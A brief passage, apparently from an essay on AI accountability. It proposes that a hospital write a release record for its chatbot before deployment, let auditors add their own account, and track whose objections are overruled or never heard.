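The hospital should write the entry before release and let the auditors add their own account, since a developer can easily invent a good reason afterward. After several releases, the record would show whether the hospital keeps overruling the same group. It would omit the objections of people nobody asked, such as patients who tried the chatbot once, found it useless and never came back.
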